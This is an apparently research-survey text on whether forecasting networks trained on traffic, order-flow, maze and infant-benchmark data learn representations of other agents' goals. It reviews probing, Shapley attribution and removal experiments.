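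The networks again learned patterns specific to the place where their training data was recorded, this time from camera footage. A Transformer trained only on footage from one fleet's cameras had an error of 19.68 on web videos, much worse than repeating the last pose, which had an error of 13.59. Adding web videos from other people to the training data reduced the Transformer's error to 12.18.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a driver's movements reveal what the car is about to do. They trained a linear probe on the Transformer's activations to predict whether a manoeuvre would begin within two seconds. The probe's training labels recorded only the coming manoeuvre, although the researchers call the task "intent anticipation". They measured average precision, on which a random ranking scores about the same as the manoeuvre's frequency. Left turns followed 1.1 per cent of the windows,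 and the probe scored 0.030, or 2.8 times chance. For hard braking it scored 2.9 times chance. It could not reliably predict lane changes in either direction.

So drivers' movements contain some evidence of their plans. But a small network trained from scratch on the same poses did about as well as the probe, which suggests that the evidence was easy to read from the movements and that training on forecasting added little. A score of 0.030 is still low, and most of the windows the probe ranks as likely left turns would be false alarms.

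### Markets with random traders

In *zero intelligence* models, traders have almost no capacity to reason. Gode and Sunder popularised the phrase, according to *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (2008). Students in classroom auctions tend to reach efficient outcomes, capturing most of the available gains from trade. Gode and Sunder argued in 1993 that traders need no intelligence to do this.

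Later models applied the idea to the limit order book. In *The Predictive Power of Zero Intelligence in Financial Markets*, buy and sell orders arrive at random, and the traders placing them have no reason to trade. Some orders change the best available price, which then affects where the next orders can go. From this feedback alone, the model produces simple formulas for the average gap between the best buying and selling prices and for how fast the price wanders.

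These formulas describe averages over a whole market. They don't predict whether the next order will be to buy or to sell, which a predictor of order flow has to do. Modelling traders as acting at random doesn't help with this, but a simple rule does.

### Large orders in small pieces

Buy orders tend to follow other buy orders, and the same is true of sell orders. Because of this effect, an order placed today helps predict the direction of orders two weeks later, according to *An empirical behavioral model of liquidity and volatility* (2007).

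To measure it, write +1 for each market order to buy and −1 for each one to sell. The *autocorrelation* C(τ) is the average product of two signs that are τ orders apart. It is zero if the signs are unrelated. In real markets it shrinks as a power of the distance:

C(τ) ∝ τ^(−γ)

For 580,000 orders in Shell shares on the London Stock Exchange between 2000 and 2002, γ was 0.53. A value near 0.5 means the correlation decays very slowly, since orders 100 times further apart are only ten times less correlated.

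The usual explanation comes from *A theory for long-memory in supply and demand* (Lillo, Mike and Farmer, 2005), which traced the pattern to investors who split their orders. An investor who wants ten million shares may not find enough sellers at once, and announcing the plan would push up the price. The investor therefore keeps it secret and buys in small pieces, perhaps for days.

In the simpler version of their model, N large orders are active at any time, each with a random direction. At every step the model picks one of them at random and trades one piece of it, and a new large order replaces any that has finished. The number of pieces, L, follows a power law with *tail exponent* α, so that the probability of a length L is proportional to L^(−(α+1)). A smaller α means more very long orders. The result then takes three steps:

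1. Long orders supply more of the pieces. The chance that a randomly chosen piece comes from an order of length L is proportional to L × L^(−(α+1)), which is L^(−α).
2. Two pieces from different large orders have unrelated directions, so on average they add nothing to the autocorrelation. Two pieces τ steps apart can come from the same large order only if it is long enough, which means longer than some multiple of τ.
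3. Adding up L^(−α) over all those lengths gives a total proportional to τ^(−(α−1)).

The decay exponent is therefore γ = α − 1, so α = 1.5 gives γ = 0.5. Lillo and colleagues simulated a billion steps with α = 1.5 and with 1, 5 or 50 large orders active. The autocorrelation matched the formula at long distances in all three cases.

A predictor can exploit this pattern with a *linear filter*, a weighted sum of past signs:

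predicted sign = w₁s₋₁ + w₂s₋₂ + w₃s₋₃ + …

Here s₋₁ is the sign of the last order, s₋₂ the one before, and so on. Once someone has fitted the weights to past data, they stay fixed. *The long memory of the efficient market* describes signs as strongly predictable by a simple linear model of this kind, and *The adaptive nature of liquidity taking in limit order books* (2014) uses a close relative, which forecasts the next sign from past order flow. (It's harder to make money from this than it sounds. The sizes of orders and the volumes on offer at the best prices shift in ways that keep price changes from inheriting the pattern.)

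The filter consists of weights and recent signs. Nothing in it represents a fund or the shares a fund still has to buy. The filter works because funds' goal of buying those shares causes a regularity in the signs, but it needs only that regularity to make predictions.

A predictor that did track the large order could go further. Suppose an observer knows that a run of purchases all belongs to one large order, and that the chance of an order having at least n pieces is n^(−1.5). After 10 pieces, the chance of an eleventh is (10/11)^1.5, or 87 per cent. After 100 pieces, the chance of another is 98.5 per cent. The expected remainder is about twice what has already traded, so an investor who has bought 100 pieces will on average buy about 200 more. This predictor estimates how much the investor has left to buy, which is closer to a goal than anything in the linear filter. It needs only a count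 of the pieces so far, like the counter at the junction. But public feeds don't show which orders belong together, and when many large orders overlap, the count is hard to work out.

### What the traders were actually doing

The same autocorrelation could also arise if investors copy one another, because purchases would again follow purchases. A linear filter would work just as well in that case, which is another reason not to conclude that it models traders. *How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand* (2008) compares the two explanations and strongly favours order splitting. *Limit Order Books* (2010) describes work by Axioglou and Skouras, who concluded that the apparent long memory in London was an artefact of traders changing their strategies once a day.

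To settle the matter, researchers needed to know who had placed each order. Sato and Kanazawa (2023), in *Can we infer microscopic financial information from the long memory in market-order flow?*, used Tokyo Stock Exchange data from 2012 to 2020 that let them follow individual trading accounts. They tested whether each trader's sequence of purchases and sales looked like a series of coin tosses, and classed the trader as a splitter if the sequence differed from that at the 1 per cent significance level. Typically, about a quarter of the traders in a stock were splitters, and they placed about 80 per cent of the market orders.

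Sato and Kanazawa then measured α from the lengths of the splitters' runs and γ from the market as a whole. In Toyota shares in 2020, α was about 1.62, so the predicted γ was 0.62. Across the stocks and years with α between 1 and 2, γ was close to α − 1. This strongly supports the splitting explanation, although the researchers couldn't see the instructions the traders were carrying out and had to infer the large orders from runs of trades in the same direction.

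They also showed that public data reveal something about the hidden population. In the original model, the strength of the autocorrelation depends on how many splitters there are. If C(τ) is roughly c₀τ^(−γ), the number is:

N = 1 / [(γ + 1)c₀]^(1/(1−γ))

With γ = 0.5 and c₀ = 0.1, this gives about 44 splitters. In the Tokyo data, such estimates rose and fell with the true number but were consistently too low. The original model assumes that all traders split their orders in the same way, but real traders don't. *Exact solution to a generalised Lillo-Mike-Farmer model with heterogeneous order-splitting strategies* (2023) extends it to traders with different strategies.

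An anonymous stream of orders carries information about types of trader, even if the usual predictor doesn't use it. A network could learn roughly how many traders in a market split their orders, and how long those orders tend to be, without estimating what any one of them is trying to buy.

### Measuring how much a neighbour matters

These baselines show how little a good forecast may need, but not what a trained network uses, because a network could represent other agents and still predict no better than a formula. Removal tests more directly address what the network uses.

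Removing one thing at a time can be misleading. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, give the example of two pedestrians who are both blocking a car. Take away either one and the car still has to wait, so each seems to have no influence. *Shapley attribution*, a method from game theory, avoids the problem by testing each input in every possible combination with the others. The Shapley value of input i is:

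φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of the other inputs, n is the total number of inputs, and v measures how well the model predicts with a given set. The fraction in front makes the sum an average over all orders of adding the inputs one by one.

Suppose a forecaster has two inputs, the target's own past and one neighbour. Its error is 4 metres with neither input, 1 metre with only the past, 3 metres with only the neighbour, and 0.8 metres with both. The past reduces the error by 3 metres if it is added first and by 2.2 metres if it is added second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 2.6 metres. The neighbour reduces the error by 1 metre if added first and by 0.2 metres if added second, so its Shapley value is 0.6 metres. The two values add up to 3.2 metres, the total reduction in error.

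Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues applied this to several leading forecasters in *You Mostly Walk Alone* (2021). To remove the target's past, they replaced it with the track of a person standing still. To remove a neighbour, they cut the connection through which the network received that neighbour's track. They also added neighbours from other scenes or other times, who could not have influenced the target.

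The target's own past accounted for nearly all of the forecasting accuracy on three common datasets: ETH-UCY, the Stanford Drone Dataset of people and vehicles on a campus, and nuScenes, which contains traffic in Boston and Singapore. The real neighbours contributed almost nothing, about as much as the fake ones. When the researchers removed all the neighbours from the forecaster Trajectron++, its average error rose from 0.30 to 0.31 on ETH-UCY and did not change on the other two (1.35 and 0.49). Its designers had credited part of its success to how it handled interactions.

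On SportVU tracks of professional basketball players, by contrast, removing the other players and the ball raised the error of Trajectron++ from 4.86 to 6.62. For a version with a separate connection for each neighbour, the error rose from 4.78 to 7.49. Real neighbours also influenced the predictions much more than fake ones did, though their influence varied from moment to moment. In one scene a player's own past explained almost everything, while in a counter-attack the ball and three other players mattered more.

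The same networks can therefore learn to use information about other people when it improves their predictions. Makansi and colleagues caution that a Shapley value near zero doesn't prove that a neighbour had no influence on the target, because the model may have failed to learn a real influence.

### Neighbours that help and neighbours that mislead

Road users in traffic interact more than people on a campus path, so the Waymo data are a harder test. Roelofs and colleagues asked people to mark every road user that could have influenced the Waymo vehicle recording the scene. Five people labelled each scene, and a road user counted as causal if any of the five marked it. Even by this generous rule, only 13 per cent of road users were causal.

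The researchers then deleted all the other agents. This should have had little effect on a forecaster that had learned what matters, and the average error did change little. For MultiPath++, one of the three designs they tested, it rose from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. But the average hid larger changes in individual scenes, because the forecasts improved in 43 per cent of scenes and the gains offset much of the losses elsewhere. Counting changes in either direction, the error in a single scene changed by 0.141 metres on average, or 37.5 per cent of the original error. Across all the models, this percentage was between 25 and 38. In most scenes the error changed by less than 0.1 metres, but in a few it changed by as much as 8 metres.

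These models did respond more to causal road users than to others. Removing the causal ones changed the error by 0.145 metres per scene, averaged across models, compared with 0.051 metres for an equal number of non-causal ones. But some of the dependence on other road users was unrelated to their behaviour. After the deletions, some forecasts did not follow the road layout, which suggests that the models had been inferring the road's position from other vehicles, even though they also had a map. A parked car can affect a forecast in this way without the model representing it as having a driver.

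In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) calculated Shapley values for individual neighbours in newer forecasters. They sorted the neighbours into those that improved a forecast and those that made it worse, then ran each model with all neighbours, only the helpful ones, and none. The errors are in metres. Only figures in the same row are comparable, because the datasets use different scoring rules.

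| Model | Data | All neighbours | Helpful only | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.053 | 0.961 | 1.116 |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 0.948 | 0.882 | 1.024 |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 |
| BeTop | Waymo, interacting pairs | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 |

On nuScenes, helpful neighbours reduced QEANet's forecast error by 0.155 metres and harmful ones increased it by 0.092 metres, offsetting about three-fifths of the benefit. For LAformer's log loss, the share was about three-quarters. Jost and colleagues describe the two effects as nearly cancelling, which is a little strong for the QEANet figure.

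The choice of helpful neighbours is also a problem, because the researchers used the true path to decide which ones had helped and then scored the model against the same path. Some neighbours will seem helpful by luck in any scene, so keeping only those would improve the model even if every neighbour's effect were purely random.

Random effects may largely determine which neighbours help a model's forecasts. Jost and colleagues trained QEANet five times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. Within each trained copy, the neighbours that helped were consistent, but they differed between copies almost as much as if they had been picked at random. If the copies had learned how drivers respond to one another, the helpful neighbours should have matched more often. Adding a component that compresses the information about neighbours improved the forecasts of several models, but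 in MTR, the only one checked for this, the helpful neighbours still differed between copies.

In the table's Waymo rows, by contrast, removing all the neighbours raised the errors by about a quarter, and the harmful neighbours barely increased the errors of MTR and EDA. Removing the road users that Roelofs and colleagues labelled as causal changed MTR's error by 61.7 per cent, compared with 12.7 per cent for removing the rest. Some of the increase in error may arise because empty streets are unusual in the training data. Even so, the claim that traffic models ignore other road users is too broad. It fits the older models on campus and nuScenes data much better than it fits recent ones on Waymo data.

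### Goals that these tests can miss

Most removal tests keep the target's own track, so they can't show that a model ignores the target's own goal, which a driver has even on an empty road. Makansi and colleagues found that forecasts depended on the target's past, but that past might have served as evidence of where the person was going or only as a measure of speed and direction.

Schöller and colleagues' tests with shortened histories are better evidence on this point, since the networks did equally well with one step of history. That result covers forecasts of 4.8 seconds. Over longer periods, a model of destinations can predict much better than constant velocity. *Pedestrian Motion Model Using Non-Parametric Trajectory Clustering and Discrete Transition Points* (2020) describes a model that learns the common routes through a place and the points where people choose between them. Its predictions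 included the pedestrian's eventual end point 95 per cent of the time, against 39 per cent for constant velocity. The comparison favours this model because it can list several possible end points. But a straight line is still a bad guide to where most people end up, and as the last section argued, goals should matter more in longer forecasts.

Average error can also hide large errors at the moments when intentions matter. Suppose two models are both wrong by 0.35 metres in 99 per cent of cases, and the other 1 per cent are close encounters in which each person has to guess what the other will do. In these encounters, one model is wrong by 4 metres and the other by 1 metre. Their average errors are 0.387 and 0.357 metres. This difference is smaller than the gap between the constant-velocity model and the networks it beat, yet the second model is the better choice for a car. The DriveMotion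 figures show a milder form of this. The Transformer had almost no advantage over a frozen pose in the quiet windows, and most of its advantage came from the active ones.

This is a good objection to any claim that intentions are irrelevant to prediction, but it also weakens the case that training will produce a model of them. If intentions affect the score in 1 per cent of cases, representing them improves a network's score very little. The improvement would be larger with training data that contains more interaction, such as basketball data.

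Even the basketball result does not show whether the network models what defenders are trying to do. It may have learned only the regularity that defenders run towards the ball, or it may also have learned that a defender is trying to stop a particular pass and will take another route if someone is in the way. Removing the ball from the input makes either kind of network less accurate.

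## Experiments in which the hidden agents are known

In a simulation, experimenters write the agents' rules and goals, so they can check whether these appear in the activations of a network trained on the simulated data. Even when many goals fit the same behaviour, they know which one the agent has. The basketball records don't allow this check because they don't show what any defender was trying to do. In simple simulations, experimenters can also calculate the best possible forecast and compare the network's forecast with it. However, simulated agents are much simpler than people, so a network may need to learn much less to predict them.

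### A market with four kinds of trader

Acero built four simulated markets on one set of exchange rules. In the simplest, orders arrive independently and at random. In the self-exciting market, each event makes further events more likely for a while, and a variant of it adds occasional very large orders and a level of activity that shifts as the session goes on. Only one of the four markets contains traders, and they come in four kinds:

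- noise traders, who place orders at random
- momentum traders, who follow the recent price movement
- mean reverters, who trade against that movement
- a market maker, who keeps orders waiting on both sides of the book

The mix of the four varies between simulation runs. The traders react to the order book, so one trader's order changes what the others do. The transformer receives only the public messages, without the senders' identities.

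A good forecaster needs an estimate of the mix of traders. Suppose the price has risen over the last 50 messages, so momentum traders will buy and mean reverters will sell. If momentum traders send 40 per cent of the messages and mean reverters send 10 per cent, a purchase from these two groups is four times as likely as a sale. If the percentages are reversed, a sale is four times as likely as a purchase. The forecaster can estimate the mix by tracking whether past orders tended to follow the price or go against it.

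Acero compared the network with an *oracle*, a formula that uses the simulator's full state, including the mix. That state doesn't specify which trader will act next, so the oracle averages over the four kinds of trader, as the mixture formula does over goals. The network had 14.2 million parameters and trained on 1.6 billion tokens. After 512 messages of a new run, its loss was within 0.011 nats per token of the oracle's.

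According to Acero, this gap is unavoidable because the network has to infer what the oracle is given. That is plausible, but for the market with traders, nobody calculated the best forecast possible for a predictor that lacks this information. Acero did calculate it for the market with independent orders, where the network came within 0.0004 nats of it.

The table shows the average loss over whole sequences, in nats per token. The short-range formula predicts each token from the previous four, the length of one message. The last column gives the loss of the exact best forecast for independent orders and the oracle's loss for the other two markets.

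| Simulated market | Short-range formula | Transformer | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent orders | 1.575 | 1.338 | 1.337 |
| Self-exciting | 1.568 | 1.336 | 1.327 |
| Four kinds of trader | 1.439 | 1.272 | 1.255 |

In the market with traders, the transformer beats the short-range formula by 0.167 nats. Its advantage is larger in the two markets without traders (0.237 and 0.232 nats). A network can therefore gain a lot from a long history even when there are no agents to model, because it can use that history to estimate the simulator's hidden quantities.

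### Reading the mix from the network

Acero tested whether the network represented the mix by fitting linear probes to its activations and scoring them on new runs. The scores are R², the share of the variation in the true value that an estimate accounts for, so a perfect score is 1.

| Share being estimated | Trained network | 22 summary statistics | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum traders | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
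| Market maker | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

The market maker's share is easy to estimate without a trained network because it affects the *spread*, the gap between the best buying and selling prices. The spread averages 1.0 tick (the smallest step in price) in the third of runs with the most market making and 17.4 ticks in the third with the least. Momentum trading is harder to detect from simple statistics, and here training made a large difference. The trained network also needed less data, with the probe's R² for the momentum share at 0.59 after only 32 messages, against a baseline of 0.26.

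Someone who knew the momentum rule could presumably write a better summary statistic, such as how often orders follow the price change over the last 50 messages, so it is fair to question the size of the gap in the table. But nobody gave the network the rule, so if it calculates something similar, it has learned from the order stream alone to compute a quantity that distinguishes one type of trader from another.

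So the network represents trader types only as a mix across the whole market. The probe doesn't identify who sent a particular order or recover any trader's plan, and these traders have no plans because each follows a fixed rule. The market maker comes closest to having a goal, since it keeps the order book stocked, but it does so with one fixed response.

The probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe reads. Acero argues that no predictor could come so close to the best forecast without using the hidden state. This is convincing for the network as a whole, but the forecasts may not depend on the particular directions the probe found, as with the near-perfect probe in the fractal experiment. Acero lists tests that change the activations as future work. The blocked-route test would also need a different kind of trader, such as one with a large holding to sell by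 the close.

### Variety, rollouts and a day of real orders

In the self-exciting market, which has no traders, Acero found that training on more market settings lowers the loss on new ones. It also made the probes more accurate. R² for the speed at which a burst of activity dies away rose from 0.32 to 0.59. The probe for the strength of the bursts did no better than on an untrained network until training covered more than 16 settings. Training on a variety of traders might similarly improve how well a network represents them, but Acero did not run the experiment in the market that has traders.

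Networks trained in one market did not always predict well in another. The network trained in the market with traders had a loss of 3.16 nats on independent orders, where 1.34 is achievable. A single network trained on a mixture of markets did nearly as well in each market as a network trained only on that one. In the market with traders, its loss was 1.277 nats, compared with 1.272 for the network trained only there.

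Closed-loop rollouts also revealed an error that one-step forecasts had not shown. Acero had each network generate 2,048 messages, executed each message in the simulated exchange, and repeated this 100 times per market. There were always orders on both sides of the book. For independent and self-exciting orders, the distribution of spreads was within 0.03 ticks of the simulator's. In the market with traders, it was off by 4.9 ticks, a large error given the typical spreads above. Acero attributes this to small errors in the network's messages, which change the book and so lead to further errors. A network can therefore come within 0.011 nats of the oracle and still imitate poorly how traders react to one another.

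Acero also tested networks trained only on simulations on one day of Nasdaq messages, from June 2012, for five large technology stocks. For this test, the training mixture included the variant with very large orders. Acero compared the networks' losses, in nats per token, with those of a simple table of how often each token occurred that day.

| Part of the message | Network | Frequency table |
|---|---|---|
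| Type of event | 1.48 | 1.50 |
| Price | 1.29 | 1.59 |
| Size | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Time since last event | 2.81 | 1.95 |

The network predicted prices much better than the frequency table did, but it barely beat the table on the type of event (an order, a cancellation or an immediate trade). Adding the variant to the training mixture reduced the loss on sizes from 1.60 to 0.91. This improvement came from a better match to the sizes of real orders, a regularity that can be learned without modelling the traders. Training on the simulations still helped. After further training on a small sample of two of the stocks, the network had a loss of 1.140 nats on the other three, compared with 1.275 for a network trained on that sample alone.

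When Acero ran the probes for the trader mix on the real messages, the readings changed systematically over the day. Acero does not present these readings as measurements. Nobody knows whether the Nasdaq traders of 2012 fell into these four kinds, and a probe fitted to four proportions will produce four numbers for any message stream.

### A network trained to watch agents with goals

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, used agents that do have goals. Psychologists use "theory of mind" for the ability to represent other people's desires, beliefs and intentions, and the researchers wanted a network to learn something similar by watching agents move around small mazes. Their network, ToMnet, has three parts, which they trained together:

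1. The character net turns each of an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers and adds the lists up.
2. The mental state net does something similar for the agent's moves so far in the current episode.
3. The prediction net takes both summaries and the current maze, and forecasts the agent's next move, the object it will end up taking and the squares where it will spend its time.

This design makes the task easier than predicting a public order stream, because the input groups episodes by agent and the network has a place reserved for a summary of each agent.

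In the simplest experiment, the agents had no goals. Each moved at random, and its type was its fixed set of move probabilities. ToMnet's forecasts closely matched those of exact Bayesian inference. Its summaries sorted agents by how often they had made each move, so they worked much like the counter at the junction.

In the next experiment, each maze was an 11-by-11 grid with randomly placed walls and four coloured objects. Every agent had its own reward function, which usually put nearly all the reward on one object. Each step reduced the reward by 0.01, taking any object ended the episode, and the agents planned the best route. ToMnet watched an agent in past mazes and then forecast its behaviour in a new one. Its forecasts broadly matched what the agents did. When the researchers limited ToMnet's summary of each agent to two numbers, agents that preferred the same object ended up close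 together. This happened even when they trained the network to predict only the next move. This matters because training a network to predict which object an agent will take in effect gives it the goal as a label.

ToMnet, a network trained only on prediction, developed a summary that tracks what an agent is trying to reach, and used it to predict the agent's behaviour in mazes where the old route no longer applied. When walls cut an agent off from its favourite object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would take another object it could reach, because this ended the episode and avoided the penalty for more steps. This nearly passes the blocked-route test, but the training mazes also had random walls, so ToMnet had already seen blockages of this kind.

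The researchers then raised the penalty for each step to 0.5 for a fifth of the agents, which generally made them take the nearest object. An agent that walks past a near object to reach a distant one shows a strong preference, while one that takes the nearest object may prefer it or may only be saving steps. If ToMnet had seen an agent go out of its way in a single past episode, it predicted that the agent would seek the same object from anywhere in a new maze. If the agent had not gone out of its way, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would take whatever was near. To do this, the network had to estimate a type (how much the agent minds walking) and a goal together.

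In a further experiment, the agents were themselves neural networks trained by trial and error. One kind was blind, another could see nearby squares but had no memory, and a third had both sight and memory. ToMnet predicted all three well without labels, including agents not in its training data. But the researchers found little structure in its summaries until they added a penalty on how much information a summary could hold. The summaries then separated the agents by kind and by the object they preferred. They also split the agents without memory into those that followed walls on the left and those that followed walls on the right, a difference the researchers hadn't known about. So a network can use types in its forecasts while storing them in a form that is hard to read. Failing to find latent agents in a network is therefore weak evidence that it has none.

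### False beliefs

People act on their beliefs, which may be wrong. The Sally-Anne test is a standard way to check whether children understand this. Sally leaves an object somewhere, and someone moves it while she is away. The child has to say where Sally thinks the object is. Rabinowitz and colleagues built a version for ToMnet. Their agents could see only a five-by-five window around themselves and had to visit a particular square before taking their favourite object. When an agent reached that square, the objects sometimes swapped places. If this happened out of sight, the agent still headed for where it had last seen its favourite.

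ToMnet received the whole maze as input, including new positions that the agent could not see. Its forecasts still matched the agents' behaviour fairly well. A swap in the agent's view greatly changed the predicted next move, while a distant swap changed it much less. But the effect declined too gradually with distance, so the network wrongly predicted that swaps somewhat beyond the agent's view would also affect its move.

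The results were similar for a ToMnet whose training data contained no swaps. Rabinowitz and colleagues take this to show that the network implicitly understands that agents act on their own picture of the world. A simpler explanation is that the network learned that objects far from an agent have little effect on its next step. This can't be the whole explanation, because the forecasts also differed between agents that could see different distances, and the network had to infer each agent's range from its past behaviour. But range of sight is part of an agent's type, and a network could represent "this agent reacts to things within four squares" without representing any belief about where the object is.

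The researchers later trained a version that reported beliefs explicitly by giving the network the agents' own reports of where the objects were, so its success doesn't show what prediction alone would produce.

### Tests designed for infants

ToMnet's training and test mazes mostly came from the same random process, so it is hard to tell how generally it can infer goals. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) made this criticism and introduced a harder test based on experiments with infants. In one experiment, babies aged five and nine months watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left and ignore a bear on the right. The experimenter then swapped the toys. The babies looked longer, a sign of surprise, when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball. Apparently, they had taken the hand's goal to be the ball rather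 than the location.

The benchmark uses videos of simple shapes in a maze. A network first receives eight videos of an agent behaving consistently, then two possible endings, only one of which makes sense given the agent's goal. The researchers measure surprise as the network's largest prediction error in each ending. The network passes if this error is larger for the ending that doesn't make sense, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The 28,000 training episodes contain the elements of the test but not in the same combinations. For example, agents in training choose consistently between two objects only when both are right beside them, while agents in the test have to cross the maze.

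Gandhi and colleagues tested three networks modelled on ToMnet. When the two objects swapped places, one network scored 26.3 per cent, well below chance, because it had learned that the agent goes to a particular location. The habit model makes the same mistake in the blocked-route test. The other two networks scored 47.6 and 48.3 per cent, and in about 70 per cent of cases they predicted that the agent would go to whichever object was closer.

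Later networks did better on some tasks. Hein and Diepold (2022), in *Comparing Intuitions About Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions*, used a transformer for video. Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024), in *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, built IRENE, which receives each frame as a graph of the objects and their relative positions. It appears to be the most recent learned model with scores on the benchmark. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, instead wrote goals into the model by hand. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model judged correctly. The 2021 network is the one of Gandhi and colleagues' three networks that predicts video.

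| What a model has to expect | 2021 network | Video transformer | IRENE | Hand-written model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent seeks the same object after a swap | 47.6 | 80.8 | 48.5 | 99.7 |
| A new agent may have other preferences | 50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 | 99.2 |
| The agent takes the other object only if its favourite is out of reach | 74.0 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 99.7 |
| The agent takes a short path | 99.2 | 97.5 | 98.1 | 94.9 |
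| Only a previously inefficient agent makes detours | 50.1 | 34.1 | 85.7 | 96.6 |
| The agent ignores the key if the barrier is not in the way | 77.0 | 91.9 | 52.4 | 97.0 |
| The agent fetches the key if the barrier is in the way | 62.9 | 64.2 | 83.5 | 99.7 |

Of the tasks here, the two with keys come closest to a blocked-route test. In the eight opening videos, a barrier surrounds the object and the agent fetches a key to remove it. A model that represents the object as the goal should predict a trip to the key only when the barrier is in the way. None of the learned networks scored above 65 per cent on both tasks. The video transformer did well when the agent could go straight to the object and poorly when it needed the key, and IRENE did the reverse. When Bortoletto and colleagues left out the training episodes with keys, IRENE's score on the task where the barrier doesn't matter rose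 from 52.4 to 92.7 per cent. They explain that a network not trained on barriers can ignore them, which is correct in that task.

IRENE's 74.9 per cent for attaching preferences to particular agents is also hard to interpret, because it scored at chance on recognising a preference after a swap. A cut-down version that received only the relations between neighbouring objects scored 98.2 per cent on the task with a new agent, but 31.7 per cent on short paths, where all the other networks scored above 90. A network can evidently score high on a single task by using something much narrower than a model of agents. Hein and Diepold similarly found in their error analysis that their transformer tended to exploit peculiarities of its training data.

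### What the hand-written model contains

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model shows that the eight opening videos contain enough information to pass. For each agent it keeps probabilities for which object the agent prefers and how efficiently it moves. If it starts with no preference between two objects and then observes eight trips to the blue one, a standard updating rule (one imaginary trip to each object, plus the real ones) gives (8 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 90 per cent, for blue on the next trip. If a wall closes off the blue object, the model removes it from the list and rescales the rest. It then works out how the agent would move towards each possible goal:

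probability of action a in state s = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)), summed over every possible action a′

Here Q(s, a) is minus the effort needed to reach the goal if the agent starts with action a, and β is the agent's efficiency. Suppose one possible step leads to a route that takes 5 units of effort and another leads to a route that takes 7. The agent takes the easier route 88 per cent of the time if β = 1 and chooses at random if β = 0. The model infers a low β for an agent that wandered in all eight videos, so it gives another detour a higher probability than it would for an efficient agent.

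This model has a goal in the full sense, since the predicted route changes with the walls while the destination stays the same, but its designers put the goal there. They also gave the model direct access to the positions of objects and tuned its measure of surprise on artificial examples. Bortoletto and colleagues left it out of their comparison because they consider those examples too similar to the test. Other hand-written models also do well on infant experiments. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) describes one that infers which of two targets an agent values more from how high a wall the agent will jump to reach each, and then predicts the agent's next choice, as infants do.

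### How far the infants got

Infants do not pass most of the benchmark either. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) showed its videos to 11-month-olds over Zoom and measured how long they looked at each ending. In the main experiment, with about 48 infants per task, they were surprised when an agent switched to a new object (p = 0.049, barely significant) and when an efficient agent took a needless detour (p = 0.008). An earlier, smaller experiment gave the same two results. Looking times did not differ significantly on the other four tasks, including the one with keys.

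Some of these failures may come from the videos. The key, for example, was an unfamiliar tool, and infants in earlier studies had understood tools they already knew or had tried for themselves. Failing the key task therefore doesn't show that a network performs worse than an 11-month-old. But the networks' pattern of results was unlike the infants'. Stojnić and colleagues put the networks' surprise and the infants' looking times on a common scale and found that the three 2021 networks differed from the infants by between 0.297 and 0.492, while an imaginary model that never registered surprise differed by only 0.143.

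The learned networks on this benchmark are small, and the newest dates from 2024, so their scores don't show what a large current model would learn. The contrast with ToMnet may come more from training data than from network design, since much of the 2021 networks' design was taken from ToMnet. ToMnet's agents crossed randomly built mazes to reach distant objects, so a summary of each agent's goal improved the forecasts throughout training. In the benchmark's training episodes, an agent choosing between two objects had both beside it, so a network could predict its steps without learning how a preference and a route combine.

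## What has been found inside predictors trained on real records

Records of real traffic and order flow don't include the goals of the drivers and traders, so researchers who have examined predictors of these data have mostly looked for quantities they could calculate from the records, such as a car's speed or the balance between buying and selling. A few datasets also record a lasting trait of the actor, such as a chess player's rating or a fruit fly's sex. Even fewer record a destination, and the most closely studied model that represents one received it as part of its input.

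### Speed, direction and type of road user

In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) examined three transformers that forecast traffic: Wayformer, RedMotion and HPTR. They sorted road users by speed, acceleration, direction (left, right, straight or stationary) and type, such as pedestrian or vehicle, and fitted linear probes for each. The probes were generally accurate. In RedMotion trained on Waymo data, the speed probe was right 94.5 per cent of the time.

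This task was fairly easy because the classes for speed, acceleration and direction describe how a road user has just been moving, and the models' input already includes past positions, orientation, speed and acceleration. The probes mainly show that the networks keep this information in an easily readable form.

Steering is more informative. Taş and Wagner took the differences between activations for fast and slow road users and reduced them to a single direction. Adding this direction to RedMotion's activations changed the forecast speed almost in proportion to the setting. A setting of −50, for example, slowed the forecast by roughly 50 per cent. In one scene, raising the speed of a vehicle about to turn right also changed its forecast route to one that fitted the lanes. The network therefore uses its estimate of speed and combines it with the map.

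None of these four quantities is a goal, since a fast car approaching a junction could be heading to many different places. Even the evidence about types is weak, because steering a forecast towards "vehicle" is nearly the same as making it faster. The direction that leads from "pedestrian" to "vehicle" was only 10.9 degrees from the direction for higher speed, whereas two unrelated directions in a network of this size would be about 90 degrees apart.

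### "Intention" as an engineering label

The Motion Transformer, a leading forecaster on the Waymo data, contains 64 "intention points" for each class of road user. *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* (Demmler, Hartung and colleagues, 2025) explains that the designers set these points before training the network, using k-means clustering to summarise the end points of all the recorded paths as 64 typical ones. The network then refines a path towards each point. Every vehicle gets the same 64 points relative to its own position, so some of them lie where there is no road.

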